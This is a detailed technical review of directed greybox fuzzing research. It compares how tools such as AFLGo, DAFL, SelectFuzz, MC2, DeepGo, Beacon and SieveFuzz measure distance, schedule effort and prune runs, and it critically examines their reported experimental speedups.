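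Kim and colleagues ran each fuzzer 40 times on each of 41 known bugs, and DAFL was the fastest on 27. For the 20 bugs that every fuzzer found in most of its runs, they report that DAFL was 1.93 times as fast as AFL and 4.99 times as fast as AFLGo, including preparation time. Excluding preparation time, it was 2.80 times as fast as AFL and 2.69 times as fast as AFLGo. AFLGo and AFL therefore ran at about the same speed after preparation, so AFLGo's distance seems to have made little difference on these bugs.

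DAFL's speed came more from restricting coverage than from its score. Kim and colleagues found that adding only the restricted coverage to AFL made it 1.73 times as fast, while adding only the score made it 1.39 times as fast. Most of the gain from the score came from trying high-scoring seeds first. Using the score only to set energy, as AFLGo uses its distance, made AFL just 1.08 times as fast.

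Following data can also miss code that matters. In another "swftophp" bug, one function selects which operations to run, and these pass values to each other through a shared stack. The function supplies no data to the crash, so DAFL ignored it. DAFL took more than three and a half hours to find the bug, while AFL took less than an hour and a half. After the researchers added the function by hand, DAFL's time fell to just over an hour.

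### The chance of getting there

The number of steps to a target is a poor guide to how likely a run is to take them. In *SELECTFUZZ*, Luo, Meng and Li give the example of two short functions that stop unless x is greater than 10 and then make a second check. In the first function, both branches of the second check lead to the crash, while in the second function, the crash happens only if that check also succeeds.

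An input with x = 5 stops at the first check in either function. AFLGo gives it a distance of 3 in the first function and 2 in the second, because the first has an extra block before the crash. But reaching the crash requires changing only one condition in the first function and possibly two in the second. SelectFuzz, which Luo and colleagues built, assumes that a run takes each branch with equal probability, so the chance of reaching the crash is 1/2 in the first function and 1/4 in the second. It uses the inverse of this chance as the distance, which gives 2 for the first function and 4 for the second, reversing AFLGo's order.

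SelectFuzz also uses the smallest distance in a run instead of the average, so a run that comes close to the target gets a small distance even if it also executes a lot of code far away. The two files with oversized pictures in the earlier example would get the same distance. A drawback is that every run that reaches the target also gets the same distance, however close it is to triggering the bug. Equal probability is also a crude assumption, because a random input almost never passes a check for one exact four-byte value.

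Like DAFL, SelectFuzz restricts coverage feedback. It records only the blocks where a run can turn toward or away from the target and the blocks that affect the values the target uses. On 18 known bugs, these made up about 2% of all blocks. SelectFuzz reproduced 16 of the bugs within 120 hours, and AFLGo reproduced nine.

Luo and colleagues also tested each of these changes separately in AFLGo. Their distance improved its speed by 39% on average, and restricted coverage made it 6.68 times as fast. The 39% isn't all due to probabilities, because SelectFuzz also works out where indirect calls lead, and the largest gains came in programs that use many of them. Part of the gain from restricted coverage comes from faster execution, since AFLGo's recording code slowed the programs by 57% and SelectFuzz's hardly slowed them.

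The results for DAFL and SelectFuzz both suggest that which inputs the fuzzer keeps as seeds matters more than how it measures distance. Luo and colleagues explain that AFLGo's distance can change a seed's energy by a factor of up to 32, but seeds that don't help reach the target can outnumber useful ones by a much larger factor. Even with little energy each, these seeds take up most of the fuzzer's time.

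### Several signals at once

*HF-DGF* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) combines control flow, data flow and restricted coverage. It replaces AFLGo's fixed distance of 10 per call with the actual number of steps through the called function. Suppose "palette" in the earlier example takes six steps to reach its call, and the target is in the first block of "copy". The call in "palette" then has a distance of 1, the start of "palette" has 7, and G has 8. HF-DGF works backwards from the target one function at a time, so it doesn't need the joint graph that took Böhme and colleagues hours to build. For several targets, however, it uses the same formula without the count.

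HF-DGF measures a seed's distance much as WindRanger does, by averaging the distances to the target from the blocks where a run can leave the relevant code. It also gives the seed a data score, which adds up the blocks that change the target's data, with more weight for those closer to the target. It then multiplies AFL's usual energy by one factor for the distance and another for the data score.

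Lyu and colleagues tested HF-DGF on the 41 bugs from the DAFL experiments. They report that on the bugs every fuzzer found, it was on average 5.79 times as fast as AFLGo and 2.56 times as fast as DAFL. But it did very poorly on some bugs. On one in "objcopy", a tool that converts compiled files, HF-DGF took more than an hour and AFLGo took 86 seconds. Lyu and colleagues blame their pointer analysis, which can't tell regions of the input apart and so marks unrelated functions as relevant.

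Such failures barely affect an average of speedups, because a bug on which HF-DGF is 50 times slower counts as 0.02, while one on which it is 32 times faster counts as 32. But for the bugs that all five fuzzers found in most of their runs, the median times add up to about 13.4 hours for HF-DGF and 6.8 hours for AFLGo.

Lyu and colleagues also removed one part at a time and compared the results with AFLGo on 18 bugs:

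| Version | Speed relative to AFLGo |
|---|---|
| Full HF-DGF | 6.98 |
| With AFLGo's distance instead of its own | 2.08 |
| Without restricted recording | 3.86 |
| Without the data score | 7.46 |

They conclude that all the parts help. But the fuzzer was faster on average without the data score, so these figures don't support adding that score. The finer distance looks much more valuable, at least on these bugs.

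### Predicted call stacks

All these distances rely on graphs that include paths no real run can take. *Beyond Imprecise Distance Metrics* (2025) avoids this by asking a language model to predict the call stack at the moment the bug occurs. Static analysis first finds the functions that might reach the target, and the model picks the most likely chain of calls among them. The fuzzer then favours seeds whose runs overlap more with that chain.

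SDFuzz needs an existing report to get its call stack. Predicting the call stack instead could extend this kind of guidance to new patches, but a wrong prediction would favour seeds on the wrong route.

### Whether a better distance helps

Most of these fuzzers change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what the distance contributes. In *An Empirical Study on the Distance Metric in Guiding Directed Grey-box Fuzzing*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) changed only the distance in AFLGo. They compared three ways of combining distances: the formula of inverses, the ordinary average, and the smallest value. They also compared three levels of detail: calls only, AFLGo's mixture of calls and steps, and an exact count of steps through each function.

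The researchers used six known bugs. Four were in "cxxfilt", a tool that decodes names in compiled programs, one was in "swftophp", and one was in "xmllint", which checks XML files. They ran each version ten times on each bug, for up to 24 hours per run.

The ordinary average was 1.51 times as fast as the formula of inverses, and the smallest value was 1.45 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant. The level of detail mattered even less. AFLGo's mixture was 1.04 times as fast as counting calls only, and the exact count was 1.06 times as fast. No level was best on all six bugs.

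This is hard to reconcile with HF-DGF, where a finer distance more than tripled the speed. The experiments used different bugs, and HF-DGF combines its distance with restricted recording, which might make the distance more useful. With only six bugs and ten runs each, Wen and colleagues could also have missed a moderate effect. Their AFLGo was set to become fully greedy only after 21 hours, but every version's average time on every bug was under 18 hours, so the distances never had their full influence in a typical run. Their formula-of-inverses version also differs slightly from the original AFLGo, because it uses that formula to average over the run as well.

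Wen and colleagues also traced each crashing input back through the seeds it came from. Most had seven or fewer generations of ancestors. The crashing inputs were much closer to the target than the initial seed, but the distance usually went up and down along the way. The crash seldom came from the closest seed, and more often came from one slightly farther away.

That is a reason not to mutate only the closest seed, but it doesn't prove that distance is useless. There may be hundreds of other seeds at any moment, so together they could produce most of the crashes even if the closest seed had the best chance per mutation. A fairer test would compare crashes per mutation for seeds at different distances.

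A mutated input's distance was on average only 13% lower than its parent's, and the median reduction was 5%. AFLGo's distance affects how many mutations a seed gets but not which bytes the fuzzer changes, so it can't make any single mutation more likely to succeed. Wen and colleagues suspect the deeper problem is that the distances are based on the number of steps to the target, not on how hard each step is. In the file-reading example, block F is one step from G whether the check there accepts half of all pictures or only those with one exact four-byte code. The second check could take a fuzzer millions of times as many tries as the first.

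## Dividing test effort by distance

The simplest way to use a distance would be to mutate only the closest seed. This fails when no input can take the short route to the target, as in this program:

```
A  is the version number below 2?          yes: go to B    no: go to C
B  is the version number above 5?          yes: target     no: stop
C  does the file contain a table?          yes: go to D    no: stop
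D  does the table have over 100 entries?   yes: target     no: stop
```

Only files with a version below 2 get to B, so B can never lead to the target. The control-flow graph doesn't show this, and it puts B and D one step from the target and A and C two steps away. A version 1 file runs A and B, so its distance is (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5. A version 3 file with a short table runs A, C and D, so its distance is (2 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 1.67. The second file needs only a longer table to reach the target, but the first has the smaller distance. A fuzzer that always mutated the closest seed would succeed only if it changed the version and added a long table at the same time.

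A short route can also be possible but unlikely. *The Progress, Challenges, and Perspectives of Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2020), a survey, points out that error-handling code often creates such shortcuts because it is short and rarely runs. *AFLGopher* (2025) tries to fix the distance by predicting which branches a run can take. AFLGo keeps the flawed distance but gives it little influence at first.

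### AFLGo's annealing schedule

AFLGo's power schedule is based on simulated annealing, an optimization method named after the slow cooling of metal. The method always accepts a better solution and sometimes accepts a worse one, which lets it escape local optima. A number called the temperature controls how likely it is to accept a worse solution. The temperature falls during the search, and near zero the method accepts only improvements.

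AFLGo uses the temperature differently. It keeps every seed that reaches new code, however far from the target, and the temperature only controls how strongly distance affects energy:

```
T = 20^(−t/tx)
p = (1 − d)(1 − T) + 0.5T
energy = AFL's usual energy × 2^(10(p − 0.5))

t:  time since the start
tx: a time that the tester chooses
d:  the seed's normalized distance, from 0 (nearest) to 1 (farthest)
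```

The search begins with exploration, when distance hardly matters, and gradually shifts to exploitation, when the closest seeds get most of the energy. Böhme and colleagues count exploitation as starting when the temperature reaches 0.05, which the formula makes happen at time tx. AFLGo multiplies AFL's usual energy instead of replacing it, so factors such as a seed's size and speed still affect how much energy it gets.

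Suppose tx is 40 minutes. At the start, T is 1 and p is 0.5 for every seed, so the multiplier is 1 and AFLGo behaves like AFL. After 10 minutes:

```
T = 20^(−10/40) = 0.473

farthest seed:  p = 0 + 0.236 = 0.236        multiplier = 2^(−2.64) = 0.16
nearest seed:   p = 0.527 + 0.236 = 0.764    multiplier = 2^(2.64)  = 6.2
```

| Time | Temperature | Nearest seed | Halfway seed | Farthest seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
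| 0 minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.47 | 6.2 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 20 minutes | 0.22 | 15 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 40 minutes | 0.05 | 27 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 80 minutes | 0.0025 | 32 | 1 | 0.03 |

If AFL would make 1,000 new inputs from each seed, AFLGo at 40 minutes makes about 27,000 from the seed nearest the target and 37 from the farthest. AFLGo multiplies AFL's number by a factor that stays between 1/32 and 32.

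The schedule doesn't correct a misleading distance. Suppose the fuzzer has three seeds for the program above: the version 1 file, the version 3 file with a short table, and a version 3 file with no table, whose distance is 2. Their normalized distances are 0, 0.33 and 1. At 40 minutes, their multipliers are 27, 3 and 0.04, so the version 1 file, which is a dead end, has a multiplier nine times that of the file with a short table, which is the most useful. Annealing helps because distance has little influence early on, so the useful file gets a fair share of the effort and the fuzzer may reach the target during that time.

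### Choosing the exploitation time

The tester has to set tx before the search starts. If tx is too short, AFLGo concentrates on whichever seeds are closest early on, before it has found other routes to the target. If tx is too long, AFLGo spends most of the search behaving much like AFL. The temperature never rises again, even if the nearest seeds never lead to the target.

Böhme and colleagues set tx to 20 hours for 24-hour runs and seven hours for eight-hour runs. The 2020 survey tried several settings in 24-hour runs on the XML library libxml, and 16 hours produced the inputs closest to the target. That test covered one program and measured distance rather than bugs found, so it doesn't establish a general rule. The schedule shifts gradually toward closer seeds before tx. After a quarter of tx, the nearest seed's multiplier is already 39 times the farthest seed's.

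Some later fuzzers decide during the run when to switch between exploration and exploitation. The one in *Multiple Targets Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2022) returns to exploration when exploitation stops producing useful seeds. It waits longer before each return because such seeds become rarer over time. *G-Fuzz* (2024), which tests Google's sandboxing software gVisor, also switches according to the state of the search.

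The fuzzer in *Beyond Imprecise Distance Metrics* multiplies AFL's energy for a seed by the seed's overlap with the predicted call stack, divided by the average overlap, regardless of how much time has passed. A seed with twice the average overlap gets twice its usual energy from the start. The fuzzer takes seeds with more overlap first, but works through the others before it starts a new round.

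### The 2017 experiments

To test whether direction helps, Böhme and colleagues compared AFLGo with AFL on ten known bugs, three in LibPNG and seven in Binutils, a collection of tools for compiled programs. AFLGo's targets were the functions in each crash's stack trace. Each fuzzer had 20 runs of up to eight hours per bug, and a failed run counted as eight hours.

The last column of this table applies the published formula, with tx at seven hours, to AFLGo's average time on each bug:

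| Bug | AFLGo's average | AFL's average | Speedup | Nearest seed's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibPNG 2011-2501 | 6 min | 18 min | 2.81 | 1.16 |
| LibPNG 2011-3328 | 40 min | 3 h | 4.48 | 2.4 |
| LibPNG 2015-8540 | 26 s | 4 min 34 s | 10.66 | 1.01 |
| Binutils 2016-4487 | 2 min | 4 min | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| Binutils 2016-4488 | 11 min | 17 min | 1.53 | 1.30 |
| Binutils 2016-4489 | 3 min | 7 min | 2.25 | 1.08 |
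| Binutils 2016-4490 | 1 min 33 s | 59 s | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| Binutils 2016-4491 | 6 h 38 min | 5 h 46 min | 0.85 | 26 |
| Binutils 2016-4492 | 9 min | 16 min | 1.92 | 1.24 |
| Binutils 2016-6131 | 5 h 53 min | 7 h 19 min | 1.24 | 24 |

AFLGo was faster on eight of the ten bugs. Averaged over all ten, a randomly chosen AFLGo run had a 66% chance of beating a randomly chosen AFL run.

Böhme and colleagues conclude that AFLGo is effectively directed, but its schedule can't easily explain these results. The largest speedup was on a bug that AFLGo found in 26 seconds, when the nearest seed was getting only 1% more energy than usual. On the two bugs that took hours, steering had plenty of time to work, but neither difference was statistically significant. The best evidence for steering is LibPNG 2011-3328, where the schedule had begun to matter and AFLGo saved more than two hours.

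The times also exclude preparation. *The Progress, Challenges, and Perspectives of Directed Greybox Fuzzing* reports that AFLGo took nearly two hours to prepare one Binutils program. That is longer than the time saved in any of the Binutils rows.

For patch testing, Böhme and colleagues compared AFLGo with Katch on 356 past changes to Binutils and the file-comparison tools Diffutils. They left out a third set of tools from Katch's original tests because those tools can delete arbitrary files and AFLGo runs them, whereas Katch only interprets them. Each target got 10 or 15 minutes, with one processor core for AFLGo and four for Katch.

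The existing tests missed 810 of the changed blocks. AFLGo reached 223 of these and Katch reached 198, including 139 that both reached. About two thirds of the blocks were reached by neither tool. Some of that code runs only on other operating systems. More than half of the changed blocks could be reached only through indirect calls or jumps, which AFLGo's graphs do not include. AFLGo also found four of the seven bugs that Katch had originally reported.

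Twelve of AFLGo's 13 new bugs were at or near the targets, and Böhme and colleagues credit direction for them. The experiment didn't include an undirected fuzzer, so it's hard to know how many AFL would have found anyway. The sanitizer also gave AFLGo an advantage over Katch, which can detect only errors that it can express as formulas.

A smaller experiment compared AFLGo with BugRedux, a symbolic execution tool for reproducing crashes, on seven old crashes. Given only the stack traces, AFLGo reproduced six and BugRedux two. This was a hard test for BugRedux, which works best with the complete sequence of calls. It was also realistic, since crash reports usually include only the stack trace.

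Böhme and colleagues also added AFLGo to OSS-Fuzz and found 26 new bugs across seven projects, judging ten of them to be security vulnerabilities. Half of the 26 were in one library, and two projects had none. In libxml2 and the Flash library LibMing, they targeted the 50 most recent changes, and three of the five bugs they found there were old ones that developers had fixed incompletely. For example, a fix in libxml2 covered the HTML parser but not the XML parser. Recent fixes therefore look like good targets, although this experiment didn't compare AFLGo with an undirected fuzzer either.

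### Searching regions of inputs

*MC2* (Shah, She and colleagues, 2022) divides test effort among regions of the input space, meaning sets of possible inputs, whereas AFLGo divides it among seeds. MC2 repeatedly splits a region in two and estimates which part contains more inputs that reach the target.

If the toy program that crashes on "bad!" takes inputs of exactly four bytes, there are about 4.3 billion possible inputs. If each step revealed which half of the remaining inputs contained "bad!", a fuzzer could discard the other half and find it in 32 steps. A blackbox fuzzer's tests show only whether each input reached the target, so a failed try rules out just one input.

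Counting the target-reaching inputs exactly is too hard, so MC2 uses a small random sample to estimate what share of inputs passes each check on a route to the target. It takes the smallest share as an upper limit for the whole route, because inputs that pass every check can't outnumber those that pass any single check. Counting how many sampled inputs reach the target wouldn't work, because they can be too rare. If ten inputs in a million reach the target, it takes about 100,000 random tries to hit one.

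If no sampled input passes a check, MC2 uses how far the values were from passing. The letter "b" has the character code 98. First bytes from 0 to 127 average 63.5, which is 34.5 away from 98, and those from 128 to 255 average 191.5, which is 93.5 away. Both groups have a variance (a measure of spread) of about 1,365. MC2 uses Chebyshev's inequality, a standard statistical bound, to limit the share that could pass:

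```
upper limit = variance / (variance + gap²)

bytes 0 to 127:     1365 / (1365 + 34.5²) = 0.53
bytes 128 to 255:   1365 / (1365 + 93.5²) = 0.14
```

The true shares are 1/128 and zero, so these estimates are poor, but they rank the correct half first, which is enough for the search.

Most inputs fail the first check and never reach the later ones. MC2 therefore forces every sampled run along the route, whatever the result of each check. If the program tries to read an invalid memory address, MC2 substitutes a random value and continues. This lets it measure every check in one run, though some of the values might never occur in a normal run.

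Because the estimates can be wrong, MC2 uses a noisy binary search, which never completely discards a region. It gives each region a weight for how likely it is to contain the input being sought. Suppose comparisons are wrong 20% of the time and two halves start with weights of 0.5. If a comparison favours the left half, MC2 multiplies the left weight by 0.8 and the right weight by 0.2, then rescales them to 0.8 and 0.2 so that they add up to 1. It makes the next split where the total weight divides most evenly, which is now inside the left half. If that half was the wrong choice, later comparisons can shift the weight back.

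### What MC2's optimality proof covers

Shah and colleagues prove that, for a fixed chance of success, the expected number of comparisons grows in proportion to:

```
log N / (1/2 − p)²

N: number of possible inputs
p: chance that a comparison is wrong
```

They also prove that no fuzzer can improve on this by more than a constant factor if each query returns a fixed amount of information with the same chance of error. The logarithm appears because one bit of information can at best halve the number of candidates. The number of comparisons rises steeply as p approaches 1/2, and the formula gives 100 times as many at p = 0.49 as at p = 0.4.

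The proof assumes that p is below 1/2, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their counting method has no guaranteed error bounds for arbitrary programs. In MC2, they sample only five inputs per region and set p to 0.01, arguing that sampling error shrinks exponentially with more runs. That argument doesn't cover errors from the forced runs or from using the smallest share. For example, if a program requires the input to have a particular cryptographic hash, near misses don't indicate which half contains the right input, so comparing the halves is no better than guessing.

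The proof also ignores constant factors, which can matter a lot in practice. MC2 keeps every input the same length as its starting seed, so it can't find a bug that requires a longer file.

In 20 six-hour runs per bug on Magma, MC2 nevertheless triggered 28 bugs, compared with 12 for AFLGo and 11 for another directed fuzzer, ParmeSan, which crashed on the PHP programs. One bug in libpng needs an image width of exactly 1,431,655,765 and three colour channels. The program triples the width and adds one, the result overflows to zero, and the program divides by it. MC2 triggered this bug in just over three minutes on average, while the other two fuzzers never triggered it.

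Shah and colleagues report that MC2 was 134 times as fast as AFLGo on average. One bug, which MC2 found in 13 seconds and AFLGo never found, accounts for almost half of that average. On the 12 bugs that both tools found, the median speedup was about 13.5, which is still much larger than most changes to the distance have produced.

### Predicting which mutations are worth making

*DeepGo* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the seeds and mutations but uses machine learning to predict where they will lead. It gives each seed a value based on its distance, its speed, whether AFL marks it as important for coverage, and how hard the unexplored branches along its route are to take. If runs have reached a check 999 times and always taken the same branch, DeepGo estimates the chance of taking the other at 1 in 1,000.

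The reward for a mutation is the change in value from the old seed to the new input. DeepGo also counts the rewards that might follow, with less weight on later ones. In the program with the impossible route, changing a version 1 file to version 3 increases the distance, so the immediate reward might be −0.1. If the next mutation adds a table and earns 0.5, a discount factor of 0.8 makes the total −0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3. This is better than a mutation that earns 0.2 with no later reward, but a fuzzer that used only immediate rewards would wrongly choose the 0.2.

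DeepGo estimates these totals by training six neural networks on the mutations it has already made and using them to predict the results of mutations it hasn't tried. A reinforcement learning system uses the real and predicted results to choose which parts of a seed to change. Another optimizer sets each seed's chance of selection, its energy and the kinds of mutation to use. DeepGo repeats this process about every 20 minutes.

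Lin and colleagues tested DeepGo on 80 targets in 20 programs, with five 24-hour runs each. DeepGo reached 73 targets, AFLGo 22 and WindRanger 19, although WindRanger failed to work on some programs. DeepGo reached only 32 without its predictions, so they seem to have helped a lot. Without the reinforcement learning and optimizer, it reached 18, fewer than AFLGo.

DeepGo had an extra graphics processor for its neural networks, so the fuzzers didn't have equal computing power. Lin and colleagues also picked only code that the undirected fuzzer AFL++ had taken between one and 48 hours to reach, so the comparison excludes anything AFL++ couldn't reach in two days.

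In a further test on 20 known bugs, DeepGo exposed 19 and AFLGo 14. DeepGo found eight of them in under 20 minutes, before its first training cycle would normally have finished, so learning probably contributed little to those results. For one of the eight, LibPNG 2015-8540, DeepGo took more than five and a half minutes and AFLGo less than one. AFLGo also found six of the bugs that took DeepGo 20 minutes or more, and DeepGo was 2.5 to 5.1 times as fast on these.

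## Stopping runs that cannot reach the target

Under any power schedule, the program still runs to the end on every new input, even if a branch near the start has already made the target unreachable. In *BEACON*, Huang, Guo and colleagues ran 24-hour tests of AFLGo on four known bugs and found that more than 95% of the inputs could not reach the target. Their fuzzer, Beacon, detects many of these runs partway through and ends them, which is called pruning.

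An input that misses the target may still be a useful seed, like "bad4u" in the toy program. Pruning a run saves only the execution time after the target has become unreachable.

### Two kinds of pruning

Beacon analyses the program before fuzzing starts. It first finds basic blocks that have no path to the target in the control-flow graph, and inserts an instruction in each one to end the run.

A block can also have a path to the target that a particular run can't take, because its variables have the wrong values. This is a simplified version of Huang and colleagues' example:

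```
1  read w, x, y and z, and calculate v
2  if x < 20, replace w with w − 15
   otherwise, replace w with 15 − w
3  stop unless z < 2y
4  stop unless v < 60
5  stop unless x < 40
6  stop unless v = y − x
7  stop unless w > 10
8  target
```

Suppose w starts at 20. Line 2 changes w to 5 if x is 10 and to −5 if x is 30. Either way, the run fails at line 7 if it gets that far. The control-flow graph doesn't show this, because every line up to 7 has a path to the target.

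To catch such runs at line 1, Beacon needs to know which starting values still allow success. The weakest precondition at a point in a program is the loosest condition that guarantees that a run will get from there to the target. Any run that violates it will miss. Beacon looks for this condition by working backwards. Just before line 7, w must be above 10. Just before line 3, the run must satisfy all five conditions in lines 3 to 7. Line 2 changes w, so going back past it means rewriting the condition in terms of the old value:

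```
x below 20:       w − 15 > 10, so w > 25
x 20 or above:    15 − w > 10, so w < 5
```

At line 1, w must therefore be below 5 or above 25. Beacon inserts an assertion that checks this as soon as the program sets w and ends the run if the value is from 5 to 25.

The assertion is looser than the full condition. An input with w = 0 and x = 10 passes it, although small values of w can reach the target only when x is at least 20. Line 2 turns this w into −15, and the run continues until a later check stops it. But the assertion takes very little compute, since it only compares one variable with two constants.

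### Keeping the ranges narrow

The exact weakest precondition isn't computable in general, and reasoning about long formulas takes a slow constraint solver. Beacon instead stores a range of possible values for each variable, a method called backward interval analysis. Ordinary interval analysis is fast but loses a lot of information, as this example shows:

| Variable at line 1 | Ordinary interval analysis | Beacon |
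|---|---|---|
| w | any value | below 5 or above 25 |
| x | below 40 | below 40 |
| y | any value | below 100 |
| z | any value | below 200 |

Ordinary analysis loses the range for w because it merges the two branches of line 2. The smallest single range that contains both "below 5" and "above 25" is the whole number line, so there is nothing left to check. Keeping every branch separate would avoid this, but the number of cases can double at each branch, so twenty branches could produce more than a million cases.

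Beacon compromises with bounded disjunction, keeping at most five cases at each point in the program. When another case arrives, Beacon merges it with the stored case that makes the result least imprecise. Suppose the limit were two, the stored cases were "below 5" and "25 to 40", and the new case was "above 55". Merging the new case with "25 to 40" would add only the values between 40 and 55 by mistake, while merging it with "below 5" would admit every value.

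A higher limit gains little. When Huang and colleagues raised it from 5 to 20 for a bug in Binutils, the share of runs that Beacon ended early rose from 90.4% to 90.8%, but the analysis took 20 hours instead of 43 minutes. With a limit of 50, the analysis ran out of memory.

The ranges for y and z come from relationship preservation. Line 6 requires v to equal y − x. This equation alone does not limit y, so ordinary analysis drops it, but Beacon keeps it. By line 4, Beacon's backward analysis has limited x to below 40 and v to below 60, so y, their sum, must be below 100. Line 3 then puts z below 200.

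The speedup from these two techniques depends on the bug. Beacon was 1.05 to 4.9 times as fast with bounded disjunction as without it, and 1.05 to 5.34 times as fast with relationship preservation as without it.

### What "provable" covers

Huang and colleagues call their pruning provable, meaning that a pruned run could not have reached the target if the static analysis is sound. A sound analysis never rules out anything the program can actually do. Merging cases preserves this guarantee because it only widens the ranges. The guarantee doesn't cover the remaining runs, most of which may still miss the target.

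It also applies to single runs, not to the whole search. Suppose an input in the example has w = 20 but satisfies v = y − x, which is hard to do by chance. An ordinary fuzzer would let it run, detect that it passes line 6 and keep it as a seed. After that, only w has to change. Beacon ends the run at line 1, before the fuzzer can detect that the input satisfies the harder condition. Pruning this run is correct but could still slow the search.

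The soundness condition matters in practice. In *One Fuzz Doesn't Fit All*, Srivastava, Nagy and colleagues (2022) tested Beacon on seven bugs, and it never found three of them in ten 24-hour runs each. They inspected the programs Beacon had prepared and found that it had pruned code needed to trigger all three.

One of the programs was a small language interpreter with a faulty instruction in the "else" branch of an if-statement. The bug occurs only if the program has already taken the "if" branch, which Beacon had blocked as irrelevant. Since the if-statement is inside a loop, the control-flow graph has a path from the "if" branch to the "else" branch. The mistake therefore seems to be in Beacon's implementation and not in the theory.

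The other two bugs were in "tiffcp", a tool that copies TIFF images. It passes a comparison function to a C standard library routine, which then calls that function. Beacon's analysis missed this indirect call and pruned the function.

### Beacon's own experiments

Huang and colleagues tested Beacon on 51 known bugs in 14 programs, with ten trials per bug of up to 120 hours each. Beacon reproduced all 51, while AFLGo reproduced 17. Beacon ended an average of 82.94% of program runs early, from about 51% for a bug in a video converter to 97% for one in "objcopy".

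The Beacon paper reports that Beacon was 11.50 times as fast on average as existing directed fuzzers, but this figure comes only from the comparison with AFLGo. The average appears to count each bug that AFLGo failed to reproduce as taking 120 hours, which understates Beacon's advantage on those bugs. On the 17 bugs that both fuzzers reproduced, Beacon's median speedup was 4.2 times, including its analysis time.

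The comparison with Hawkeye is weaker because Huang and colleagues had to use the times reported in the Hawkeye paper, as its code isn't public. Beacon was 3.6 and 5.7 times as fast on two hard Binutils bugs, but only 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast on the easier ones.

Pruning also helped fuzzers that don't use distance, making AFL 6.31 times as fast on average and AFL++ 11.86 times as fast. With its checks on variables, Beacon was between 1.1 and 18.4 times as fast as a version that pruned only blocks with no path to the target.

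Some of the speedups are too large to come only from cutting runs short. On one "swftophp" bug, Beacon ended 72.3% of runs early and was 26 times as fast as AFLGo. If all runs would otherwise take about the same time, skipping 72.3% of them entirely would allow at most 3.6 times as many runs. The rest of the speedup may come from luck, from pruned runs being unusually long, or from the fuzzer no longer collecting seeds in irrelevant code. DAFL and SelectFuzz avoided collecting such seeds by restricting coverage feedback, and this helped them. But on the bugs that AFLGo also reproduced, Beacon still covered about 91% as much code as AFLGo before triggering them, so it hadn't narrowed the search very much.

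Huang and colleagues also used Beacon to test whether developers had properly fixed known vulnerabilities. It found 14 incomplete fixes, nine of them in LibMing, and eight new bugs. AFLGo found six incomplete fixes. The developers confirmed all of Beacon's findings.

### Updating the pruning during the search

Beacon fixes its pruning before the first run, so it cannot later correct for a call it missed. SieveFuzz, built by Srivastava and colleagues, updates its pruning while it runs.

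SieveFuzz works with whole functions and ignores the values of variables. It keeps a table with one bit per function. Each function checks its bit when it starts, and the run ends if the bit is off. Functions whose bits stay on include those that lead to the target through a chain of calls and those that run and return before the target is reached, such as a function that sets up data the target needs.

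The graph initially lacks indirect calls. If it contains no route to the target, SieveFuzz fuzzes the program without restrictions until a run makes an indirect call that completes one, and then starts pruning. Whenever a later run makes a new indirect call, SieveFuzz adds it to the graph and recalculates which functions to block. This let it keep the comparison function in "tiffcp" that Beacon had pruned.

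Reanalysis takes little time because new indirect calls are rare. SieveFuzz recorded at most 87 in a 24-hour run, and all the repeated analysis took less than six seconds. On average, SieveFuzz blocked 29% of functions.

Srivastava and colleagues tested SieveFuzz on ten bugs in nine programs, with ten 24-hour runs each. On average, SieveFuzz found a bug in 7.1 of its ten runs, AFL++ in 5.2, and AFLGo in 5. The average times were 3.49 hours for SieveFuzz, 8.36 for AFL++ and 6.73 for AFLGo. These times leave out failed runs, so a fuzzer that succeeds rarely but quickly looks better than it is. On the interpreter bug, for example, AFLGo's average of 1.71 hours comes from a single successful run, while SieveFuzz succeeded in all ten runs and averaged 2.45 hours.

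AFL++ is a fairer baseline than AFLGo because SieveFuzz is built on AFL++, whereas AFLGo is built on the older AFL. AFL++ also found the interpreter bug in all ten runs and took 2.43 hours, so blocking 54% of the functions made no difference. In another program where SieveFuzz blocked 54% of the functions, it found the bug in five runs and AFL++ found it in nine. Pruning helped much more in "listswf", a tool for Flash files, where SieveFuzz blocked only 12% of the functions and cut the average time from about three and a half hours to one.

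Srivastava and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SieveFuzz's advantage over AFLGo grows with the share of functions it can block. Their analysis excludes the three artificial programs, including the two with 54% of functions blocked. They call the remaining correlation of 0.30 strong, but it is weak evidence because it rests on at most seven bugs.

### Calls that the fuzzer never sees

SieveFuzz can miss routes to the target. Once it has found one route, it blocks every function that isn't on a known route. If a blocked function makes an indirect call that leads to the target another way, SieveFuzz can't discover the call, because the function never runs. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but did not encounter it in their tests.

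Sometimes SieveFuzz doesn't find even a first route to the target. *TOPr* (Niddodi, Nagy and colleagues, 2023) describes a memory leak in the image library giflib that lies behind two indirect calls. SieveFuzz's runs never made either call, and it failed to reach the target within an hour.

Their fuzzer, TOPr, assumes that an indirect call can lead to any function with a matching signature, meaning the types it accepts and returns. If the call passes two pointers and expects an integer, TOPr keeps every function that accepts two pointers and returns an integer. This approach can keep a lot of irrelevant code, but it needs no updates during fuzzing, and TOPr found the leak within the hour. The matching could still miss a function if the program converts its pointer to a different type. Niddodi and colleagues report that, on 24 programs, TOPr triggered bugs 85% faster than SieveFuzz but only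 8% faster than AFLGo.

Another way to limit the harm from a wrong graph is to prune at random. FGo, which Lau (2023), in *FGo*, presents as an extension of AFLGo, gives a run a fixed chance of ending at each block that has no distance to the target:

```
chance of surviving k such blocks = (1 − p)^k

p = 0.1, k = 1:     0.90
p = 0.1, k = 20:    0.12
```

The method usually stops a run fairly soon if it cannot reach the target, and will probably let a run that can reach the target continue even if it passes through a wrongly labelled block. It needs no extra analysis because AFLGo has already calculated the distances.

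But a missing distance doesn't reliably show that a run can't reach the target. Lau assumes that once a run enters a block with no distance, it can't get back on a route to the target. AFLGo gives no distance to any function that can't reach the target through a chain of calls, even if the function runs and returns before the program reaches the target. If a run executed twenty blocks in such a helper function, FGo's rule would end it 88% of the time, even if it was on the right route.

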